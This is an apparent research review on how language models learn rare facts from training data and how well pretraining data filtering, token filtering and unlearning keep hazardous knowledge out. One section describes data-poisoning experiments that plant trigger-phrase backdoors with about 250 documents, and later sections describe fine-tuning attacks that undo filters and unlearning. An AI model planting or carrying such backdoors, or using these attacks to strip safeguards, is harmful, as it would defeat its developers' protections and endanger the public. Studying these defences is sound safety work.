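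The experiment mainly tested low-precision training, which saves computing power by doing much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In the web-text mixture, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures as the 16-bit model to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text was only about 2% higher. With biographies alone, it needed 1.32 times as many, and the difference in loss was 0.5%. The ratios fell to 1.30 and 1.26 when both models were tested in 16-bit arithmetic, so some of the gap came from using 4-bit arithmetic in the test.

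The loss barely reflects such a difference because it is an average over text, and rare facts make up little of the text. Lu and Zhang divided their invented people into nine equal groups, seen 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The group seen 256 times supplies 256/511 of the biographies in training, or about half. The four groups seen eight times or fewer contain nearly half of the people but supply only 15/511 of the biographies, or 3%, so a model could learn nothing about those people and still have a very low average loss. Two models with equally good losses may therefore know different amounts about rare subjects, including hazardous ones, and the number of exposures a fact needs will not be exactly the same under different training recipes.

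### One fact in many documents

Lu and Zhang knew how often each fact appeared because they had invented the facts. A developer with a real corpus can count documents or repeated passages, but counting how often a fact occurs is very difficult, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out. The same laboratory method may be worded differently in the original paper, later reviews, a textbook and forum posts about failed attempts.

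Suppose that 16 unique documents describe a method and the developer makes two passes over the data. The model gets 32 exposures to the method, well inside the range where Lu and Zhang's models were learning. But the documents will not all give the same details. If all 16 explain what the method is for but only two state the exact quantities, the model gets 32 exposures to the purpose and four to the quantities. It should learn the outline of the method long before the details. For some dangerous procedures the details are the hard part, so a count of documents about the subject could also overstate what the model learns.

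Wei and colleagues' results with paraphrased biographies suggest that exposures add up across differently worded documents. A further test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggests this. Models trained on some documents about an invented event became better at predicting other documents about it, although they improved nearly as much on documents about events they had not been trained on.

Whether a model can still use a fact also depends on what it trains on afterwards. In an experiment from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one new fact and then ten more in sequence. It could still answer only 8 to 9% of questions about the first fact when each later fact came as a repeated statement, but 44 to 48% when the later facts came as varied examples. The form in which it had learned the first fact made little difference. Even when the model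 could no longer answer questions about a fact, the original statement could remain more probable than before training. The experiment covered only 24 original facts, and training on one fact at a time is very different from ordinary pretraining. But web text is varied, so experiments that follow a fact with repetitive material may exaggerate how completely models forget.

### Frequency relative to the corpus

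Whether a model learns a fact depends on the rest of the corpus as well as on how often the fact appears, because all the training data compete for the same parameters. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text in different proportions and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Below a critical proportion, a model learned almost none of the biographies, and above it the number rose quickly. In one case, 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the data for a 70-million-parameter model. Its accuracy on them was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

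Frequency explains much of the difference between that result and Lu and Zhang's, in which even smaller models learned facts from 10 to 100 exposures. Three thousand appearances in 512 billion tokens is one every 170 million tokens, while 10 to 100 appearances in a billion tokens is one every 10 to 100 million. The facts that the models learned appeared more frequently, even though they had far fewer exposures in total.

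Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by capacity. A well-trained model should use its limited capacity wherever that lowers the loss most. In simplified form, suppose that a fact comes up f times per training token. Each bit of capacity that the model gives to the fact lowers the average loss by about f bits per token. The same bit would also lower the loss on web text, but by less and less as the model grows. If the reducible part of the loss on web text is A × M^(−a), where M is the model's capacity and A and a are positive constants, an extra bit lowers it by aA × M^(−(a+1)). The fact is therefore worth learning only if

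f > aA × M^(−(a+1))

Gu and colleagues found that the critical proportion fell as a power of model size, both for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. They also found that a model memorized more biographies in total when some were discarded at random, because each remaining one appeared more often in training.

The formula has a useful consequence. If a developer enlarges the corpus in proportion to the model, the number of exposures needed is the critical frequency multiplied by a corpus size that grows with M:

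n ∝ M^(−(a+1)) × M = M^(−a)

The number of exposures needed then falls slowly as models grow. With a = 0.3, for example, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, would need half as many.

The 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies when they made up about 30% of the data, so each one appeared about once every 110 million tokens. If the relation held for a model a thousand times larger, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the threshold would be very roughly 17 exposures with a = 0.3 and 66 with a = 0.1. Nobody has tested the relation over such a range. The true number may be higher, because the relation describes a model that has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and one exposure teaches a real model very little. Still, the extrapolation suggests that a large model might learn an isolated fact from tens of exposures,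 and probably not from one or two.

### The 250 planted documents

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Experiments seem to show that a larger corpus does not dilute the effect of a fixed number of these documents, as would be expected if frequency matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Across 72 models, 250 documents were enough at every size and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

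Souly and colleagues found much the same when the attack taught a different behaviour, switching from English to German, and when it took place during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed.

The simplest explanation, similar to one Souly and colleagues give, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution, as in the formula above. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the attack worked about equally well. With model size fixed, four times as much data should have made some difference.

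The poisoning test may have been too coarse to detect dilution. It used only three document counts, so a requirement that rose from 120 documents to 240 would have looked constant. 250 exposures is also a lot by the standards of memorization research. In the Hubble experiments, the losses on text with 256 copies separated it perfectly from unseen text even in the larger corpus, so dilution was visible only at lower counts. In the poisoning test, 100 documents failed to teach even a very simple rule, so the result does not show that models learn almost anything from a handful of documents, as is sometimes claimed.

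The trigger probably matters too. An unusual phrase occurs almost nowhere else in the corpus, so little of the clean text pulls the model towards a different continuation, whereas a fact about a common subject competes with all the other training text about that subject. In the Llama experiments, similar-looking phrases seldom set off the planted behaviour, so the model had tied it to the trigger quite precisely. *Poisoning the Genome*, a 2026 study of models trained on DNA sequences, found that a planted association took hold when its cue was rare in natural sequences and failed when the cue was common, which supports the explanation based on competing text. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments also support it, since a special marker at the start of the useful biographies removed most of the harm from competing text.

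Finally, the model had little to learn to produce the planted behaviours. Producing gibberish requires no new knowledge, and Pythia could already write some German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that, for a more complex behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model, about 2,500 documents produced an effect in only 1.4% of test prompts after later training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to particular simple behaviours and is not a general threshold for learning.

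Planted associations can also fade. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the language switch gradually became less reliable. The rate depended on how they had arranged the planted examples.

A hazardous fact may be attached to a rare technical name that few other documents mention. As with a planted trigger, this rarity could protect the fact from dilution. But the fact may take many more bits to store than a switch to gibberish, and nobody has planted 250 documents that repeat it. The poisoning result is therefore a good reason not to assume that a huge corpus will cancel the effect of a small cluster of documents, but it is weak evidence that a model will learn a procedure from two or three.

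### A string, a fact and a skill

A model that has trained once on a unique string, such as a password or an exact sequence of characters that occurs in one document, will very rarely reproduce it. The Enron results, the insertion experiments and the measured effect of one exposure all support this. The evidence is strongest for unique strings, although the models in these tests were small by current standards.

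A fact that appears in only a few independent sources is the hardest case to judge. Lu and Zhang's experiment suggests that a small model will seldom learn a fact from fewer than about ten exposures, and Gu and colleagues show that the required number depends on the rest of the corpus. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall less prominent material, although none of it was as obscure as a fact with three sources. The poisoning experiments show that a few hundred documents can affect a model trained on a corpus of any size tested so far. Between three documents and a few hundred, the outcome probably depends on the size of the model, how distinctive the subject is and how many passes the developer makes over the data. A filter's success depends on how many accounts of the fact it misses, in any wording, rather than how many copies of one document.

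A skill can be spread over a whole literature without depending on any one document in it. Gu and colleagues found some direct evidence of this using a corpus of mathematical web pages. They removed every document that contained the word "slope" and added worked examples of finding the slope between two points. The coordinates were random whole numbers from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million different questions, far too many for their 70-million-parameter model to memorize. Yet the pattern was the same as for the biographies. The model gave almost no correct answers when the examples were below a critical share of the data, and it improved rapidly above that share. Each example contributed to the skill, although hardly any two were alike.

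Extraction tests and duplication counts are of little use here, because a model can acquire the skill without memorizing any of the text that taught it. Deleting one paper from a large literature should change almost nothing. Deleting most of the literature could matter much more if it pushed the subject below the threshold, but the threshold is lower for a larger model, so developers would have to delete more of it. Finding a slope takes one short formula, whereas practical laboratory work draws on many kinds of knowledge, most of them harmless and common in the training data. A model could therefore have much of the background for a dangerous skill even after its developer removed every document about the danger itself.

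## Experiments that remove a subject from the training data

Exposure counts give only an indirect estimate of what a model will learn about a subject. A more direct method is to delete the subject from the corpus, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on everything. Four experiments published since August 2025 have done this, two by filtering text related to weapons and two by filtering medical text. All four tested the models on proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close to a hazardous subject. Medicine is a convenient proxy because small models can learn a measurable amount of it and researchers can check whether the filter damages the neighbouring subject of biology.

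### A keyword list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes its method in the most detail. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered biology related to biological weapons from the training data. They started from 24,453 scientific papers that belong to WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves.

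The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 of the papers, and the researchers dropped any terms that were also common in general biology papers. A web page with fewer than two of the terms stays in the corpus. Almost 92% of 410 million web documents passed this simple text search.

The second stage is a small classifier trained to tell the relevant papers from other text, including general biology. It checks the documents that the list flagged and clears the harmless ones. Running both stages on the whole corpus would add 0.83% to the compute needed for training.

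The list is broad and includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and worked questions. For one filtered model, they removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For another, they used the list alone in the first phase and both filtering stages in the second, where they removed 4.96% of documents. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

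A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. They also ran a version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. The most probable answer, adjusted for length, counts as the model's choice.

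| Test | Unfiltered | List only | List, then classifier in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 868 questions that are harder to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing when they rated each answer separately, but about 9 points above it on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Some of that margin may be real knowledge that the filter missed or that general biology supplies, and some is probably test-taking skill. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the second phase of training to try to reduce the model's knowledge, but its scores rose on several of the tests. They suspect that the documents helped it exploit patterns in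 the questions.

Further training on nearly 100,000 general multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

The unfiltered model was weak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the 868 questions. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a modestly trained model from learning what it otherwise would have. A stronger model would have learned more without the filter, and might have had more ways to learn the same material despite it.

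### How 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They scored every document in the corpus with a small language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful content, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each dataset. Their post describes these models only as medium-sized.

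Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above random guessing. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so the share of the original advantage that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

and the filter removed the other third. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. But it also turns a drop of 2.9 points into a large percentage, and it magnifies the uncertainty. Each accuracy carries a margin of 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

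By the same formula, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 to 46% of the advantage over guessing on all 1,273 questions. On the 868 harder questions they removed about half, and with answers rated separately they removed between 84% and all of it. The choice of test therefore affects a filter's apparent success more than the differences between the two projects do. The comparison between the projects is rough, because the models differed and Anthropic did not exclude guessable questions.

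Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds for Anthropic's filter. At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code or ordinary chemistry and biology, while the results for mathematics were noisy. They did not test how easily further training could undo the filter's effect.

The comparison of classifiers by Chen and colleagues shows that a high score on a convenient test set is weak evidence that a filter will work. They first ranked the candidates on artificial documents, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the researchers added the prompted classifier as a second check on what the small model had flagged, the resulting filter slightly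 raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial ones.

### Deleting words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph concerns the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They cite GPT-2 as an early sign that short passages matter, because it learned some French from phrases scattered through its English training pages.

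Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while trying to preserve biology. They compared two ways of removing a medical token. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the token as context but is not trained to predict it. The second also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labelling tokens by hand would take too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They found 600 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B that respond to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule captures phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical by itself. They then used the labels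 to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It reads the text in both directions because the words on either side can show whether a word like "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters and varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering harmed the models' performance on biology less than document filtering did.

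They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

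Such ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. In this study the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. The unfiltered models that match the two filtered ones on medical text would have roughly

1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

Token filtering made a model as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model about an eightieth of its size, or 22 million parameters. That is well below the smallest model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the tested sizes. The figure also doesn't measure how much more computing power an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, which is measured separately.

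Loss could exaggerate the effect, because the filter acts directly on the prediction of medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of these questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model in other sciences, except that the token-filtered ones did slightly worse in biology. In open-ended answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

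### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, they flipped a random share r of its labels, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. Flipping a correct label makes it wrong, and flipping a wrong one makes it right, so a classifier with accuracy a has a new error rate of

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

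With a = 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown from filtering fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off, because more errors do little to worsen a filter that is already poor.

Random errors leave a few medical words visible in nearly every medical document, whereas a real classifier may miss one topic or style of writing almost entirely. The test therefore measures the effect of scattered leaks and gives little idea of what happens when a filter misses a coherent body of text.

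A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold so that it removes even slightly suspicious text. In models of up to 521 million parameters, this more aggressive filtering separated medicine from other subjects better as the models grew, and larger models could learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But the most aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything, and a developer short of good text may not want to discard half of it.

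Token filtering tolerated crude labels better than random ones. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier on labels that covered whole sentences or documents, so that every word in a medical document counted as medical, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, classifiers built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for classifiers built on a 224-million-parameter model. The larger token classifier was more accurate than its teacher, while the larger document classifier was less accurate. These results matter for hazardous subjects, where expert labels are scarce and a good set of features may not exist.

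### Facts in the prompt and refusals

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's parameters but leaves intact its general ability to read and reason about text. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of papers related to biological threats. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering therefore offers no protection when the user or a search tool supplies the missing information.

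A developer may also worry that a model ignorant of a subject cannot recognize it well enough to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model whose training data had medical tokens replaced refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

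Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. In support of this, its internal activity distinguished medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered model's did, but separated neurology from infectious disease less well. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would find it harder to make it refuse only one branch.

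Filtering seems to work for knowledge but much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was more susceptible to prompts full of examples of compliance. They suggest that a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method but not to be rude or comply with a request. The poisoning experiments fit this view, since the planted behaviours required no new knowledge.

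### Filtering and unlearning under further training

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to keep working after fine-tuning. The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, which modifies a finished model and so takes far less compute than training a new one. Before any fine-tuning, the two look about equally effective. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject disrupts its internal activity. Scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking on multiple-choice questions, and with filtering when the models rated each answer separately.

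When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model soon recovered its performance on WMDP-Bio, while the filtered models did not improve. If the Wikipedia text had taught the answers, the filtered models would have learned them too. The circuit-broken model must have still had the knowledge before fine-tuning, much as commercial models retained the text of books that they refused to recite.

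In a stronger attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers used to write WMDP-Bio questions. Two passes through the papers covered 305 million tokens in about 10,000 updates. The filtered models' scores rose but remained below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred updates.

In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI counts a filtered model as tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered baseline after fine-tuning, even if the score has risen. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an unlimited supply of good text, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little of it.

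The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that someone who can run 100 updates can easily run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting suitable text, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That sum includes writing the questions, which an attacker would not need, so it probably overstates the obstacle for this subject, though text on a truly dangerous procedure could be much harder to collect.

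Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison for medicine, using an unlearning method called RMU. It trains a finished model so that its internal activity on medical text points in a random direction, while its activity on other text stays the same. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the amounts of text needed, relative to RMU, were:

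| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, replacement | 13 |

By this measure, ordinary document filtering has only a small advantage over unlearning. RMU started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but the gap closed almost immediately. How badly a model performs on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to teach the model that subject.

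Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist questions with the answer in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. The combination also helped against prompts containing several solved examples. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the combined model and then supplied the abstracts.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used some of the text that a filter removes, which is normally discarded, to make the subject harder to learn later. The method alternates ordinary training on filtered text with occasional suppression steps, each of which raises the model's loss on a batch of medical documents (gradient ascent).

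Glarou and Jaggi ranked the documents in the same educational corpus by medical content and removed the highest-ranked 20% of tokens. The suppression steps used only the top 5%. They ran one suppression step after every 50 ordinary steps, which added about 2% to the computation. They trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The table shows how many million tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers.

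| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the number of tokens required about 20-fold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. General loss hardly changed, although predictions of the correct answers to biology questions got somewhat worse. RMU added little at any size. Token filtering outperformed document filtering by a factor of only about 2, compared with almost 9 in Rathi and Radford's largest models. Their models were bigger and their filters were different, so the two results need not conflict.

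Gradient ascent has a bad reputation in unlearning because it tends to damage a model's other abilities. When it is used during training, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps can repair that damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other ways of suppressing medical text in small models, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability.

Training software keeps running averages of past updates and uses them to shape the next one. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the 113-million-parameter model's loss on PubMed rose by 11.0, compared with 0.5 when each kind of step had its own. Although the first model predicted medical text far worse, both took about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning to restore as a model with filtering alone. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

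The 20-fold gain also depends on the measure. In longer attacks on the two largest models, Glarou and Jaggi tracked the loss on correct answers to medical questions as well as on PubMed text. DETER outperformed document filtering throughout, but token filtering matched it by the end. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The 2.09 million tokens are still only 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

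### Comparing 0.10 million tokens with 300 million

In DETER, a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, while filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had still not caught up after about 300 million. These figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't mean that filtering was 3,000 times more durable in *Deep Ignorance*.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | *DETER* |
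|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions | Loss on PubMed papers |
| Subject removed | Biology related to biological weapons | Medicine |
| Amount removed | 5–9% of documents | 20% of tokens |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
| Original training | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Meaning of the figure | End of the test, with filtered models still behind | Point where the filtered model caught up |

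The measure probably matters most. Because loss averages over every token, a model can quickly lower it by learning the standard phrasing, common technical terms and predictable structure of medical papers, without learning many facts. A question about a particular virus is harder to answer that way. In DETER, the 0.10 million tokens used for fine-tuning are about 75,000 words, while the filter had removed about 4 billion tokens, or 40,000 times as much. So few papers can't replace the facts in all that text. Fine-tuning must mostly have taught the model how medical papers read, or helped it use what it had already learned from the text that remained.

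A filtered corpus still contains a good deal that helps with medicine, because medicine overlaps with biology, nutrition and everyday health. The specialized virology in WMDP-Bio overlaps with fewer other subjects, and the keyword list also removed much of the ordinary biology related to it.

Scale accounts for part of the gap. As a share of the original training text, the two amounts are

0.10 million / 21 billion ≈ 0.0005%

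305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

which reduces the difference from about 3,000-fold to about 110-fold. It isn't clear that the share is the right comparison, however. In DETER, the number of tokens needed after document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, even though their training text grew ninefold.

Both experiments compare a fine-tuned filtered model with the unfiltered model, but Glarou and Jaggi report the point at which their filtered model caught up, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 300 million tokens, before theirs had. Their model may have needed only slightly more text to catch up, or far more. Glarou and Jaggi also chose, for each model, the learning rate that restored the medical loss fastest. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for all their attacks, and a better-tuned attack might have needed less text.

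The results are therefore compatible, since a filtered model can quickly regain its fluency in a subject's literature and still lack many of the facts in it. Neither team reports both measures on the other's models, so the size of each effect is unknown. Accuracy on questions is the more relevant measure for judging misuse, because fluent medical prose with the wrong facts is of little use. But the multiple-choice questions test isolated facts, and a person attempting a dangerous procedure would need the model to combine many facts correctly.

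## How far filtering can be relied on

The filtering experiments used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A developer who relies on a filter for safety has a harder problem, because the filter will miss some documents, a capable model may work out missing facts from the remaining text, and a user can supply the facts after training. Filtering also has drawbacks, and developers publish little about how they filter.

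### Documents that a filter misses

Suppose that a corpus contains 2,000 documents about a dangerous procedure and that a filter has a recall of 95%. The number of documents left is

2,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 100

How much a model could learn from those 100 documents depends on what they cover. For simplicity, suppose that the procedure has 100 essential details and that each document explains one of them, with 20 documents for each detail. If the filter misses documents at random, about 36 details will have no documents left, 63 will have one to three, and only one or two will have more. With two passes over the data, the model will see nearly every detail six times or fewer. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned a fact from so few exposures.

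Real filters classify documents by their wording, so their misses are not random. If a keyword list omits the name of one technique, the filter may miss most documents about that technique and catch nearly everything else. Recall could still be 95%, but five details might each keep all 20 of their documents and get 40 exposures, which may be enough for a model to learn them.

The documents a filter misses may also repeat one another. A keyword list drawn from scientific papers, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, will probably do worst on forum slang, outdated terminology and other languages. Posts on one forum often copy each other, and documents in a less common language may be translations of the same few guides. A hundred missed documents could therefore be near-copies of a handful of texts, and near-copies reinforce memorization much as exact copies do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight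 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists extending filtering to more languages, and to data other than text, as an unsolved problem.

Recall is difficult to measure. A labelled test set, like the one for the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, contains only the kinds of document that someone thought to look for. To find the unexpected kinds, a developer would have to sample the text that the filter let through. With 100 hazardous documents left among 400 million, the developer would have to check about 4 million to expect to find one. A second classifier could do the checking, though it might miss the same kinds of document as the first.

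A model can learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses, as GPT-2 did with French. OpenAI removed non-English pages from the model's training corpus. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, reports that a language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes. Yet GPT-2 could translate French into English, scoring 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. That was better than some earlier systems trained without paired translations, but far below the 33.5 of the best one. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5.

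The filter therefore made GPT-2 bad at French but did not remove the ability entirely. This case is only partly comparable to hazardous text. The ten megabytes of French left in the corpus amount to over 1.5 million words, about three times as much as 100 ten-page documents. They also made up 0.025% of GPT-2's corpus, whereas 100 such documents would be about 0.0000045% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a share more than 5,000 times smaller. French also shares much of its vocabulary with English, and some of the French phrases in the corpus appeared next to their translations. The case is better evidence that a model can learn a broad skill from traces of data than that it can learn a procedure from a few stray documents.

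### Facts worked out from the remaining text

A model might also infer a fact that no document in its corpus states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing any distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. In another, a model fine-tuned on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased.

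Treutlein and colleagues had censored training data in mind, but their models had an easier task than a filtered model would. The models were trained on many clean hints about one hidden fact and had already learned a great deal about Paris, so they only had to connect a code to a familiar place. A model that has learned nothing about a laboratory method has nothing familiar to connect the hints to. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this and later work as signs of a "surprising ability" to generalize from training data, and leaves open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from text that passes a filter.

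The most direct evidence comes from protein language models, which read protein sequences instead of text and learn to predict hidden amino acids. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and some on versions without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored by how well their rankings correlated with laboratory measurements.

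From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much, despite training on no viral proteins, although the margin of error is wide (13 to 60%). This filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, which may explain part of the result. At the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of how well a virus functions more than it hurt predictions of how stable its proteins are. That would make sense if stability follows rules that hold for all proteins and viral function depends on facts specific to viruses.

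Models that do original research might rediscover what a filter removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an open-weight model that worked through 167 assignments to improve the controller of a simulated human body. At the start the body collapsed within seconds, and by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the training reward did not improve the arm movements, the model ran its own experiments on the simulator.

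In that project the model could test every idea on a computer, many times and with little effort. Much hacking can be tested the same way, by checking whether a program breaks into a test system. Filtering is therefore likely to be a weak defence against a capable model's cyber skills. But many details in a biological protocol were discovered by trial and error in a laboratory, and reasoning from textbooks would not reliably yield them. A model could propose experiments to rediscover them, but a person would still have to carry out those experiments.

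### Facts supplied after training

Filtered models can still use hazardous text that a user pastes into the prompt or an agent finds with a search tool. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such text almost as well as the unfiltered one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count data curation among the leading defences for open-weight models but call it incomplete for this reason.

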